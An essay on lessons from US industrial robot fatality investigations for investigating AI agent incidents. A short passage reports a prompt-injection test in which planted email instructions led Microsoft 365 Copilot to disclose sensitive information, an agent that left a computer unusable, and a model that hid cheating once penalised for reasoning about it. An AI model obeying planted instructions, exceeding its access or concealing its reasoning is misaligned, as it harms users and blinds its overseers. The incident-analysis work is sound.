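# Lessons from industrial robot fatality investigations for investigating AI agent incidents

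## Robots, fatality investigations and AI agents

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves parts or tools in a factory or warehouse, such as a jointed arm or a driverless forklift. American factories began using these machines in the early 1960s. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, dates the first robot in a car plant to 1961, where it pulled parts out of a die-casting machine. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, gives an estimate of more than two million robots at work worldwide by the end of 2018.

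Some industrial robots have killed people, and since the early 1980s government investigators have visited the plants afterwards to find out why. Their reports record what the worker was doing near the robot, why the robot moved, and what might have kept the two apart. AI agents, which act through software, now cause harm too, and the practice of investigating that harm is new. The question here is which parts of the robot investigators' method also apply to agents.

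### The robot cell

Traditional industrial robots work in a robot cell, a fenced or enclosed space that holds one or more robots. Each robot has an arm, a tool at the end of the arm (such as a gripper or welding torch), and a controller, the computer that reads the sensors and runs the program. Workers use a hand-held control called a teach pendant to program the robot or move it manually.

*Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes a hydraulic robot doing an ordinary job, taking cast parts out of a die-casting machine and carrying them to a trimmer. This kind of cycle needs nobody inside the cell. A sensor signals that a part is ready, and the arm reaches in, grips the part, swings across, lets go and returns. The controller then holds the arm still until the next signal. Sometimes the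 machine stops because a sensor or part is not in the state the program requires. This is called a fault, and a person often enters the cell to clear it.

During automatic running, the protections keep people away from moving machinery, mostly with a fence. The gate in the fence has an interlock, a device that stops the machine, or keeps it from starting, while the gate is open. Where a gate would get in the way, a light curtain can replace it. This is a row of light beams across an opening, wired to stop the robot when a body breaks a beam. NIOSH recommended light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors as a backup even where the gate has an interlock. Such a backup is useful because a gate switch does not detect someone who climbs the rail. Emergency stop buttons let a worker who sees trouble halt the machine at once.

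During programming, however, the programmer may have to stand next to the arm while it has power. The robot then runs in manual mode, at no more than 250 millimetres (10 inches) per second, and the programmer holds a three-position switch, often built into the teach pendant. The arm can move only while the switch is in its middle position, so it stops if the programmer lets go or clenches in fright. OSHA warns that some of the safeguards that work during automatic running may be inactive in manual mode.

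### Stopping a robot and cutting its energy

A robot that stands still may be switched off, faulted, or between two steps of its program, and these states look the same from outside. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the system was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker, although nobody had pressed start.

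In cells that people and robots share, a "safety-rated monitored stop" halts the robot when a sensor detects a person but deliberately keeps the motors powered, which reduces wear on the hardware and lets the robot resume sooner. The robot may restart automatically once the system detects that the space is empty, which is safe as long as the detection works. An emergency stop is stronger, but a colleague who cannot see into the cell can still reset it. Even with its power off, a machine may still hold energy in springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders, and a raised arm can drop if a hydraulic line leaks.

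Hence lockout/tagout: cutting a machine's energy and fixing a personal lock and tag so that nobody can restart it during work on it. The rule behind it, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), covers servicing and maintenance in which an unexpected start-up or a release of stored energy could hurt employees. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool*, an online tutorial, gives the steps in a fixed order:

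1. Before the shutdown, the worker who will apply the lock finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much, what they can do to a person and how to control them.
2. Someone shuts the machine down by its established procedure, so that the stop itself creates no new danger.
3. The worker finds every device that separates the machine from an energy source, such as a disconnect switch or a valve, and uses it.
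4. The worker fixes a lock or a tag to each of these devices. A lock holds the device in the "off" position. A tag only tells people not to move it.
5. The worker drains, disconnects or restrains whatever energy remains in the machine.
6. Before touching anything, the worker checks that the isolation has worked.

The sixth step is easy to skip, but it catches mistakes in the other five, such as overlooking a second power feed.

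A stop button sends the controller a command, which a later command can reverse. A lock keeps the power off regardless of what the controller or anyone at the panel does. But lockout can't be used for some troubleshooting and nearly all programming, because that work needs the power on. For those tasks OSHA relies on manual mode, in which the worker's safety depends on the robot's slow speed and a handheld switch.

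### The first US death

A robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee, in January 1979 at the company's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The robot was a five-storey storage system in which one-ton carts with mechanical arms moved castings on and off shelves. *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press story in the Michigan Daily, reports trial testimony that the system had been giving apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, so someone asked Williams to climb up and fetch parts himself. An arm hit him in the head. Layne writes that the robot kept working and that 30 minutes passed before anyone found him.

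Other accounts differ in the details. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Sullivan (1987) wrote for the Michigan Court of Appeals that Williams entered the third level of the racks "to investigate a malfunction" and died on 26 January, a day after the date given in the newspaper. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The manufacturer, a division of Litton Systems, alleged that Ford had let Williams in while the lockout system was off and had never sent him to the training Litton provided.

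### Three kinds of inquiry

Most of these details come from a civil lawsuit, whose purpose was to settle who must pay. Williams's estate sued Litton for negligent design and for failing to warn him, and in August 1983 a jury awarded $10 million. A Litton spokesman said that the equipment was not at fault, and the company later settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford and lost twice. Sullivan held that a company accused of its own active negligence could not recover its losses from another party in this way. Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, reached the same result for the Michigan Supreme Court, reasoning that workers' compensation law had abolished an employer's liability for damages of this kind and that Ford had never expressly agreed to take it back on. Neither court had to decide whether the lockout was off that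 day, which is the first thing anyone trying to prevent another death would want to know.

An enforcement investigation is an inspection by OSHA, or by a state counterpart, to decide whether an employer broke a rule. OSHA wrote its robot chapter to help compliance officers judge robot systems and "abatement methods", meaning ways of correcting the problems they find. The agency can cite an employer only if a rule applies to that employer and the evidence shows a breach. A bad choice by the robot's designer can therefore contribute greatly to a death but have little bearing on whether the employer is cited.

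The third kind belongs to FACE, the Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation programme, which NIOSH runs with state partners. FACE investigates selected work deaths to prevent similar ones, not to punish. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* refers readers to the FACE reports for recommendations on prevention. The programme investigated its first robot death in 1984, when a die-casting operator died after entering a cell without cutting the power. FACE investigators look for contributing factors, which are conditions or acts without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe. A death can have many contributing factors, and none of them has to be a legal breach.

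An OSHA inspector may treat a missing lock on a power switch as a violation of the lockout rule, and a manufacturer's lawyer may use it as a defence, as Litton's did. A FACE investigator treats it more as a starting point, because the useful thing to learn is why a trained worker went in without locking out. The switch may have been far away, the job may have needed power, or everyone in the plant may have done the same.

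### AI agents and their incidents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through tools such as a browser, a code environment or an account. Many agents are built around a language model. Code called scaffolding passes inputs to the model, carries out its actions and connects it to the tools. The activity log records this process and can contain the agent's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and tool calls.

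*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent incident as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. In one of its examples, a user gave an agent remote command access to a computer, and the agent's changes to the system left the computer unusable. In another, security testers planted instructions in an email that got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to disclose sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Planting text that an agent treats as an instruction is called prompt injection.

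Whether the second example is an incident at all depends on a distinction drawn by the OECD, the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call something an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be:

- injury, or damage to health, including mental health;
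- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, under which they also put financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses therefore count as hazards, and on a natural reading a test that exposes a weakness without hurting anyone does too. The definitions of incident and hazard both cover misuse and interactions between several agents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept both definitions as the basis for an international reporting format in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

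Factory inspectors and the OECD use the word "hazard" differently, which can cause confusion. To an inspector, a hazard is a source of danger, such as the gap between a moving arm and a post, whether or not anything has happened there. The OECD's term covers that and also near misses, which a plant would log as events. The difference matters in practice because a FACE investigation starts from a death, while most of what an agent investigator could learn from will be smaller harms and near misses.

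Work on AI incidents already borrows from other fields. Ezell and colleagues build on human factors methods, which trace an accident back from the last error to the conditions and the organisation behind it. They point to aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels, from organisational influences down to unsafe acts. This is a causal taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for contributing factors that lets investigators compare cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites NIOSH on using incident information to evaluate safety measures. Extending this borrowing to the robot cases is an inference, and some of the differences between robots and AI agents count against it.

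OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. An agent's surroundings are web pages, files and messages, which change constantly and which an attacker can write. A robot arm also has a fixed reach, so the investigator knows where to look and who was in danger. An agent can act wherever its accounts and tools allow, and the person it harms may be a stranger who doesn't know an agent was involved. Agent investigators may have better evidence, because an agent can leave a written account of its reasoning and a robot can't. That account may be unreliable, however. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

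## How robot deaths are identified and counted

Investigators can study a robot death only if someone tells them a robot was involved. In the early years, they could miss even a well-known case. A NIOSH bulletin, *Occupational Fatality* (1985), called the die-casting operator's death in 1984 the first documented robot death in the United States, "based on information available to NIOSH". But Robert Williams had died five years earlier, and newspapers had covered the trial.

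*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, explains that the FACE team in Washington State still has to find robot cases by searching the state's injury records for keywords and going through workplace inspectors' reports. The paper attributes this to a lack of standard codes for robot injuries. Without a code, nobody can pull the robot cases out of a database and count them.

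### A keyword search of the census

The most careful US count of robot-related deaths is by Layne, a NIOSH researcher who searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries for 1992–2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs this census with the states. Its staff gather documents on each death, such as death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government investigation files, and normally use at least two to confirm that the death was work-related. They write a short account of what happened, then assign codes to it, including one for the event, such as a fall, and one for the source of the injury, such as a type of machine.

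None of the census's codes for the source of an injury was specific to robots. A surgical robot, for example, shared its code with many other kinds of medical equipment. Layne therefore searched the written accounts for "robot", "cobot" (a robot built to work alongside people), "autonomous", "driverless", "laser guided" and similar terms. The search also included "lifting arm" when the account mentioned a machine such as a die caster or a palletizer. It could not use brand names because the census accounts leave them out.

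Layne then read every match to confirm that a robot was part of the event. If a robot arm knocked a worker into another machine, the death counted even if the other machine killed the worker. A fatal fall during maintenance on a robot also counted. A death did not count if the account mentioned robots only because the victim normally worked with them.

This left 41 deaths. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the accounts, so a search for that word alone would have missed five. Layne lists "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) as terms that might have found more, and believes the search may have undercounted. Searching for robot terms would still miss an account that mentions only "a machine". The census itself is probably a smaller problem, since Layne cites a study suggesting that records drawn from several sources capture manufacturing and machinery deaths well.

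### What the 41 accounts contain

Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths (83%) and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases (78%), the account described the robot striking the worker while moving under its own power. Thirty-two of the deaths occurred in manufacturing, including 12 at makers of vehicles and other transport equipment. Ohio and Michigan, the centre of the US car industry, had six deaths each.

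Of the 41 accounts, 24 (59%) mentioned maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of these specified the task, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The event codes alone would have missed at least 13 of the 24 maintenance deaths. Only 11 of the 41 deaths had the code for being caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning. Another 14 had a catch-all code for people caught in running machinery, and the remaining 16 had other codes, such as those for transport incidents.

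The design of the codes probably explains part of the gap. Each death has a single event code, which has to cover both how the worker was killed and what they were doing. If a driverless forklift runs over a technician who is repairing it, a coder may reasonably choose a transport code, and the statistics then don't show that the technician was making a repair. Older coding habits are a less likely explanation, because Layne recoded the deaths before 2011 by hand to match the newer system.

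The written accounts are hard to compare over time because they got longer. Clerks mentioned maintenance in 8 of 19 accounts (42%) between 1992 and 2004, and in 16 of 22 (73%) between 2005 and 2017. BLS greatly enlarged the space for the accounts from 2011, so the rise may reflect fuller accounts rather than a larger share of deaths involving maintenance. Layne treats all the shares taken from the accounts as lower bounds, since maintenance may have been going on even where the account doesn't include it.

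Layne's figures allow a rough check on whether fuller reporting explains the rise in maintenance mentions. Every robot is of some type, such as a welder or a forklift, so the share of accounts that give the type should change only if the reporting changes. That share rose from 10 of 19 to 20 of 22, a factor of 1.73, and the share that mention maintenance rose by the same factor. With so few deaths, the exact match is partly luck, but fuller reporting could account for the entire rise in maintenance mentions. These accounts aren't enough to determine whether the share of deaths involving maintenance also rose.

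### The earlier figure of 61

NIOSH (2017) reported a much higher figure of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 when it announced a new research centre for workplace robots. Layne covered those years and two more, but found 20 fewer deaths. Both figures come from the same census, according to ISHN's trade magazine report *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), so the difference must lie mostly in how the researchers decided which deaths involved a robot. The exact reason is unknown because NIOSH's announcement gives no search terms or definition, and Layne does not mention the earlier figure.

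Two plausible explanations are that the earlier team used a wider definition of a robot or that it counted unchecked keyword matches. Unchecked matches can be very misleading. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" show nine deaths among the 20 latest cases, from January 2019 to February 2024. One of the nine workers died of natural causes. Only three of the nine case titles mention a robot, while others mention machine rollers, a die or a concrete board. Some of those may still be robot deaths, but a person has to read the case to find out.

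The figure of 41 is more trustworthy because Layne published the search terms and the rules for including a case. NIOSH now cites Layne's paper on its overview page about workplace robots.

### Deaths per robot and per worker

Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year. *Robotics research in other industries*, a slide presentation (Carr, 2023), put the 41 deaths under the heading "Traditional robots have a good safety record". That may be true, but the count alone isn't enough to establish it, because 1.6 deaths a year would be a far worse record for a thousand robots than for a million.

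EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots* cites a 2021 industry estimate of more than 310,000 industrial robots in US factories. Dividing 1.6 deaths per year by 310,000 robots gives a rough rate of 5 deaths per million robots per year.

This figure is shaky because it divides deaths since 1992 by the number of robots in 2021, when there were far more of them. If the average stock over the whole period was half the 2021 figure, the rate doubles to about 10 per million. The seven deaths from mobile robots may also not belong in the calculation, since Layne classes driverless vehicles as service robots and an estimate of industrial robots may leave them out.

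Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years, with no clear rise or fall. Between 1993 and 2017, yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. If the number of robots in use in the US grew similarly, the risk of death per robot fell considerably.

The danger to a worker depends on how many hours people spend near robots, so even a sound rate per robot would not measure it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2023* (2024) reports 5,283 deaths across all US jobs, or 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers. Two invented staffing levels show how much the comparison with robots depends on exposure. If each of the 310,000 robots had one full-time worker near it, 1.6 deaths a year would be about 0.5 per 100,000 workers, a seventh of the average for all jobs. If one worker looked after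 ten robots, the rate would be about 5 per 100,000, which is above the average.

The average understates the risk to maintenance workers even more. If well over half the deaths happen during tasks that take up a small part of a robot's working life, an hour of maintenance must be far more dangerous than an hour of normal operation. Calculating how much more dangerous would require a record of maintenance hours.

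Other researchers have used exposure figures to study how robots affect work injuries in general. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) describes a finding that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. That reduction would include injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous jobs, so robots could reduce injuries overall and still kill people who repair them.

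### Injuries that did not kill

Deaths are rare, so researchers have also looked at injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) used the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. These reports cover amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. They come only from the 32 states and territories under federal OSHA, not the 22 that run their own programmes.

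Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in 2015–2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. They also looked for patterns in what the workers were doing and what triggered each accident, and concluded that the employers' accounts needed more structure and detail, a difficulty Layne also had with the census.

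*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, which include minor injuries. Its keyword search allowed for misspellings such as "robto" and returned 2,399 claims. Three reviewers independently read each claim and rated how certain they were that it involved a robot. They kept 1,076, so more than half the matches were false positives.

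In 85% of these claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work. About a fifth of the injuries came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or loading workpieces, and in 202 claims the robot had no power. The "robot-related" label on these claims therefore covers much more than a moving arm hitting someone.

| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
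|---|---|---|---|
| Records | US census of work deaths | Employers' severe injury reports to OSHA | Compensation claims in Ohio |
| Years | 1992–2017 | 2015–2022 | 2001–2020 |
| Cases | 41 deaths | 77 accidents | 1,076 claims |
| Cases per year | 1.6 | about 10 | 54 |
| Involving mobile robots | 17% | 30% | 6% |

The share of mobile robots ranges from 6% to 30%, but the studies cover different years and places and very different degrees of harm, so this range is not evidence of a trend. Totals from other countries, such as the 369 Korean accidents in 2009–2019 that *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* analyses, are hard to compare for the same reason.

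A database of a thousand robot injuries can still miss most of the deaths. The Ohio data contain one claim for death benefits in 20 years, whereas Layne found six deaths in Ohio over a largely overlapping period. The most likely reason is that most very large employers insure themselves and so do not appear in the state's claims. At least 29 of Layne's 41 deaths happened at employers with more than 100 workers.

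Suresh and colleagues found that yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and they suggest that better safety standards may have helped. However, they lacked reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate rates. Claims would also fall if plants with robots employed fewer people, or if more of those plants began to insure themselves.

They also found that three-quarters of the claims involved "collaborative" robot use, but many of these probably involved ordinary industrial arms with a worker close by. They counted applications such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative, and their data start in 2001, before the safety standards for collaborative arms, which they date to 2012 and 2016.

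When a claim did not give enough detail, the Ohio study's reviewers marked the answer "undetermined", a practice worth copying. It lets readers see that 55% of the claims did not establish whether the robot was in a cage. Layne's figures do not show how often it is unclear whether maintenance was involved. An account without the word "maintenance" may describe a death during ordinary production or during a repair that the writer did not mention.

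### Whether robots now have a code

Layne wrote in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was "exploring the possibility" of separate codes for robots. BLS had released a draft of a new code system in 2020. Its notice for the draft, *Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities*, gives drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of new entries but does not mention robots. BLS has used version 3.02 of the system for deaths from 2023 onward, but it is unclear whether that version has a code for robots.

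The Bureau of Labor Statistics' published totals by event don't show how many deaths involved robots. For 2024, *Fatal occupational injuries by event or exposure* lists 44 deaths of people struck by running equipment during maintenance, cleaning or testing. That figure covers powered equipment of every kind and doesn't count robots separately.

The 2020 draft usefully added a separate list of codes for the worker's activity at the time of the injury, a detail the census already recorded. Because maintenance has its own code, deaths during maintenance can be counted regardless of how the worker died, whether under a forklift or in a fall.

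Coding has also spread to non-fatal injuries. OSHA first applied the standard codes to employers' written accounts in its 2023 data, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). The codes make similar cases easier to group, but they help identify robot injuries only if they can distinguish robots from other machines. Older cases will stay hard to find unless someone recodes them.

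### Counting AI agent incidents

None of these studies deals with AI agents, so applying their lessons to agent incidents is an inference. The most direct lesson is that whoever counts agent incidents needs to publish rules for which cases qualify, or two teams with the same records may reach totals as different as 61 and 41. Ezell and colleagues include harm that an agent causes indirectly, which leaves many borderline cases. If an agent changes a setting and a service fails a week later, the failure probably belongs in the count, much as Layne included a worker whom a robot had knocked into another machine. If a company that uses agents loses data for an unrelated reason, the case should be excluded.

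Reports also need searchable fields. Someone who searches an AI incident database for "agent" will miss a report that uses "chatbot", "assistant" or only a product name. A form could have fields for whether an agent took part, what task it was doing and what kind of harm followed, each with "unknown" as an option. It should also record the product and version. Suresh and colleagues similarly suggest including robot model numbers in injury reports.

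However, fixed codes become outdated. BLS used version 2.01 of its codes from 2011 until the 2023 data, and AI agents change much faster than factory machinery. Investigators would be wise to keep the full written account with the codes so that later researchers can sort the cases again, as Layne did.

Calculating a rate of agent incidents also requires a measure of use. Ten incidents in a million tasks is a hundred times the rate of ten incidents in 100 million. The number of agents would be a poor measure, because an operator can run thousands of copies for a few seconds each. Completed tasks or actions on outside systems would work better, preferably split by type. Robot deaths cluster in maintenance, and agent incidents may also cluster in a small class of tasks, such as those that let the agent delete files or spend money.

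Use should be easier to measure for agents than for robots, since the companies that run agents can count tasks from their activity logs, although they may prefer not to publish the totals. Counting incidents is harder. A death at work nearly always leads to a death certificate and often an inspection, so there are records from which the census can identify it. But an agent can damage a stranger's records without anyone noticing, and a company that doesn't look for such harm will report a very low incident rate.

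## What investigators collect after a robot death

The census accounts are too short to explain a death. A reader may learn that a robot crushed someone during maintenance, but not how wide the gap in the barrier was or whether colleagues also used it. FACE investigators visit the plant to collect these details.

Their method derives from the research of William Haddon Jr, and it assumes that an injury has several causes and is usually preventable. As Higgins, Casini and colleagues explain in *The Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation program’s role*, investigators collect facts about the energy that did the damage, the worker, and the physical and social surroundings. They do this for the time before, during and after the event. (Public-health researchers call the source of energy the "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.)

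### Choosing a case and learning of it

NIOSH's *Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Program* lists robot-related deaths among its five current priorities, along with tree care, forklifts and warehousing, tow trucks and waste collection. NIOSH and its state partners completed 3,435 reports in nearly 40 years. About 15 American workers die of injuries on the job every day. At that rate, some 219,000 would die in 40 years, so FACE has reported on fewer than 2% of deaths. Investigators also choose cases by priority rather than at random, so their reports are useful for learning how deaths happen but not for estimating how common each kind is.

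Investigators need to hear of a death quickly, before the employer alters the machine and witnesses forget details. *Enhanced Program in Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, by Rosenman, Stanbury and Yoder, describes how Michigan's FACE programme (MIFACE) learned of deaths between 2001 and 2015. Most notices came from internet news alerts, the state regulator's telephone hotline, death certificates and the state police. But death certificates and compensation claims often arrived months later, too late for a timely visit.

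The time investigators take to reach the site varies a lot. In 1999 Iowa's investigators reached a farm two days after a death because a resident had heard about it on the radio and told them. After the 1984 robot death, the medical examiner reported it to a Consumer Product Safety Commission scheme for deaths involving products, and the commission told NIOSH. The NIOSH team arrived 33 days after the accident. When a robot killed a Michigan worker in 2001, MIFACE learned of it the same day through the regulator's hotline, but first visited 17 days later.

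### Getting the employer's consent

FACE depends on the employer's consent. In Michigan, the programme writes to a senior person at the company to ask for a visit. Rosenman and colleagues report that the programme approached 826 employers between 2001 and 2015, and 607 of them (73.5%) declined. It carried out 189 site investigations, only 17 of them in manufacturing. Over the next six years, there were 35 site investigations and 950 confirmed deaths, according to Rosenman (2021) in *Expanded Program in Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*.

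The refusals may bias FACE's findings. Employers who fear a lawsuit have the most reason to refuse, and two Michigan employers who had agreed to a visit wanted to consult a lawyer once the investigator arrived. If plants with the worst failings refuse more often, the published cases will make the average plant look safer than it is. Nobody can check this from the reports, because they don't cover the plants that refused.

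After a refusal, investigators can still collect the police report, the medical examiner's findings and the regulator's file. MIFACE staff wrote 359 summaries of deaths that only the regulator had investigated. Industry safety staff had asked for the summaries because a typical enforcement report listed the citations without describing how the person died.

Peck and Rosenman explain in *Michigan Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation* that, if the employer agrees, a MIFACE researcher may accompany the regulator's inspector to spare the company a second visit. The researcher can also interview the inspector. However, arriving together probably makes it harder for workers to believe that the researcher has no part in enforcement.

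### A death at a die-casting machine, 1984

NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* on case 8420 describes the death of the die-casting operator, which was FACE's first robot case. The company, in Michigan, had about 280 employees and had automated two of its 24 die-casting machines. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) adds that the company had bought the robot second-hand. State officials had already investigated the death, so the NIOSH team stressed to the employer that its visit was for research.

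An epidemiologist, a safety engineer and a mechanical engineer made the two-day visit. They first met the director of manufacturing, who described the company's production, training, injury record and use of robots. Then they watched both robots at work and recorded them on slides and videotape. They interviewed several operators, the worker who had found the victim, the foreman on duty, the president of the local union, both rescue squads and the city dispatcher. The other operators knew what people in the plant actually did around a guard, which an engineer could not learn by inspecting it, and the rescuers knew how the victim's last minutes in the cell had gone.

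The barrier was a safety rail with an interlocked gate. The report gives a gap of 32 inches between the gate and the die-casting machine, and one of 19 inches between the far end of the rail and the trim press. A worker could walk round the gate without opening it, so the interlock would not stop the robot.

At about 1 p.m. on 21 July, the operator entered the cell through one of these gaps or by climbing over or through the rail. Nobody saw him go in. He had an air hose, so several colleagues thought he wanted to clean scrap metal off the floor. The hose was long enough to reach any part of it. The operator at the next machine heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. He found the man trapped between the back of the robot and a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to stop the arm if it swung out of control.

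The team did not publish its findings as a grid, but they fit Haddon's scheme well:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Ran a 27-step automatic cycle of about one minute | Stalled against the man's chest but kept pushing | Let go only when the director of manufacturing used a second teach pendant |
| Worker | Had 15 years' experience and a recent one-week robot course; colleagues had warned him | Went in while the robot was running, perhaps to clean | Suffered cardiac arrest and died five days later |
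| Workplace | Had two gaps in the barrier and no working sensor behind it | Had a pole close to the back of the robot | Hid the cell from the next operator's view |

The victim's conduct takes up a small part of this grid, yet the team concluded that his behaviour "may have been" the major factor. He had taken the course, and colleagues had warned him and had previously seen him inside while the robot was running. But those earlier incidents also show that the warnings weren't working and that people in the plant knew it.

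Rosenman and colleagues define a root cause as a factor whose removal would have prevented the death. By that definition, the pole was as much a root cause as the victim's decision to go in, because without the pole the robot would have had nothing to pin him against at that spot. The gaps are less clearly a root cause, because he might have climbed the rail if there had been no gaps.

The team's recommendations fit the grid better than its conclusion does. The first was to use fences with interlocked gates instead of rails, and the second was a warning that posts like this one can create places where a worker gets trapped. Later ones covered training and supervision. One supervision recommendation was to discipline anyone who entered without first putting the robot on hold or powering it down, which is odd for a programme that does not assign blame.

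None of the recommendations covered how to free a trapped worker, although coworkers had struggled with one teach pendant and then had to fetch another from the second robot. The published accounts of the case don't explain why the first pendant failed. Sanderson and colleagues later suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction.

### What NIOSH told other plants

In December 1984, NIOSH sent out its alert on the case. It no longer named the victim's behaviour as the major factor. It attributed the death to a wider failure of workers to recognise all the hazards of robots, since people watch the arm and may think the space behind the machine is safe. The call for discipline was gone too. Seven design measures came first, among them:

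- barriers that keep workers out of the space between a robot and any post;
- more clearance around moving parts, because a robot often needs more room than the person it replaces;
- instruments for diagnosing faults from outside the robot's reach;
- a second worker, ready to switch the robot off, whenever someone has to be within its range;
- floor markings that show how far the robot moves.

The alert gives a plant manager better advice than the original report's conclusion, but it leaves out the most useful measurement. It states that the rail surrounded two sides of the robot's working area and that the victim went "over, through, or around" it, but it does not mention a gap as wide as a door. A manager with a similar rail could have read the alert without thinking to measure the space at the rail's ends.

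The explanation of the death changed from one account to the next. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), a bulletin from NIOSH's parent agency, gave three possible factors without ranking any of them first: the operator's overconfidence, a rail that was poor at stopping deliberate entry, and the hazard of the pole, which no one seemed to have recognised. A year later, Sanderson and colleagues at NIOSH again called the victim's behaviour the possible major factor, but also wrote that neither he nor the management had perceived the danger of the pole. The facts in these accounts barely differ, so a reader can use the evidence without accepting any ranking of the causes.

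Sanderson and colleagues changed one claim from the original report. After the death, the employer closed the gaps with a chain-link fence, which the report said made unauthorised entry "impossible". Their article says only that the fence made entry "more difficult", and notes that workers sometimes climb fences. The later wording is more accurate, but the article doesn't tell readers that it corrects the report.

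### A death at a moulding machine, 2001

MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, the report on case 01MI002, has better evidence of the sequence of events. A machine injected molten plastic into a mould, and a robot travelling on a frame above it lifted out each finished part. The company's production-monitoring cameras recorded part of what happened on 19 January.

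The victim, aged 29, had set up the machine a few days earlier. That afternoon a colleague reminded him to return some borrowed tools. After clocking out he went back to the machine, climbed the steps to the operator's platform and looked in through the closed gate for about 12 seconds. He left the platform as the mould closed. About 20 seconds later he was on camera again, having climbed on top of the machine and put his head between the robot and its frame. The robot then left its home position to fetch the next part and crushed his head against the frame's upright support. A full machine cycle took about 50 seconds.

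This timing helps explain how the robot could surprise him, since it stood still at its home position between parts. In 1984 the investigators had only a neighbour's estimate of how long a hose had been hissing. Recordings a company makes for other purposes are worth requesting immediately, before someone overwrites them, and the same is probably true of an AI agent's activity log.

On the first visit, the MIFACE researcher could not watch the robot working because an operator was taking the parts out by hand. The researcher returned later to learn more about the robot system and talk to other employees. MIFACE also obtained the autopsy results, the police report and the regulator's account. A member of the committees that write safety standards for moulding machines helped with MIFACE's report.

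Opening the machine's gate stopped the robot, and three devices kept the mould from closing on anyone who reached in. A mat inside kept a new cycle from starting while someone stood on it. None of these safeguards protected a person who approached from above. The company had added the robot six to eight months earlier without guarding the space it moved through or doing a risk assessment. It had trained the victim in lockout and told staff to keep away from that side of the machine, but it had given no training specific to robots.

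The state regulator issued no citation. MIFACE still put guarding the robot first among its recommendations, followed by a risk assessment and robot training. The robot did not meet the industry's safety standard, which was voluntary. The regulator could have used the standard to support a charge under the employer's general duty to keep a workplace safe, but did not have to.

MIFACE was careful with evidence that could have turned readers against the victim. His urine tested positive for the drug PCP, but his blood contained none. MIFACE explained that some cough medicines cause the same urine test result and concluded that he probably had not taken the drug.

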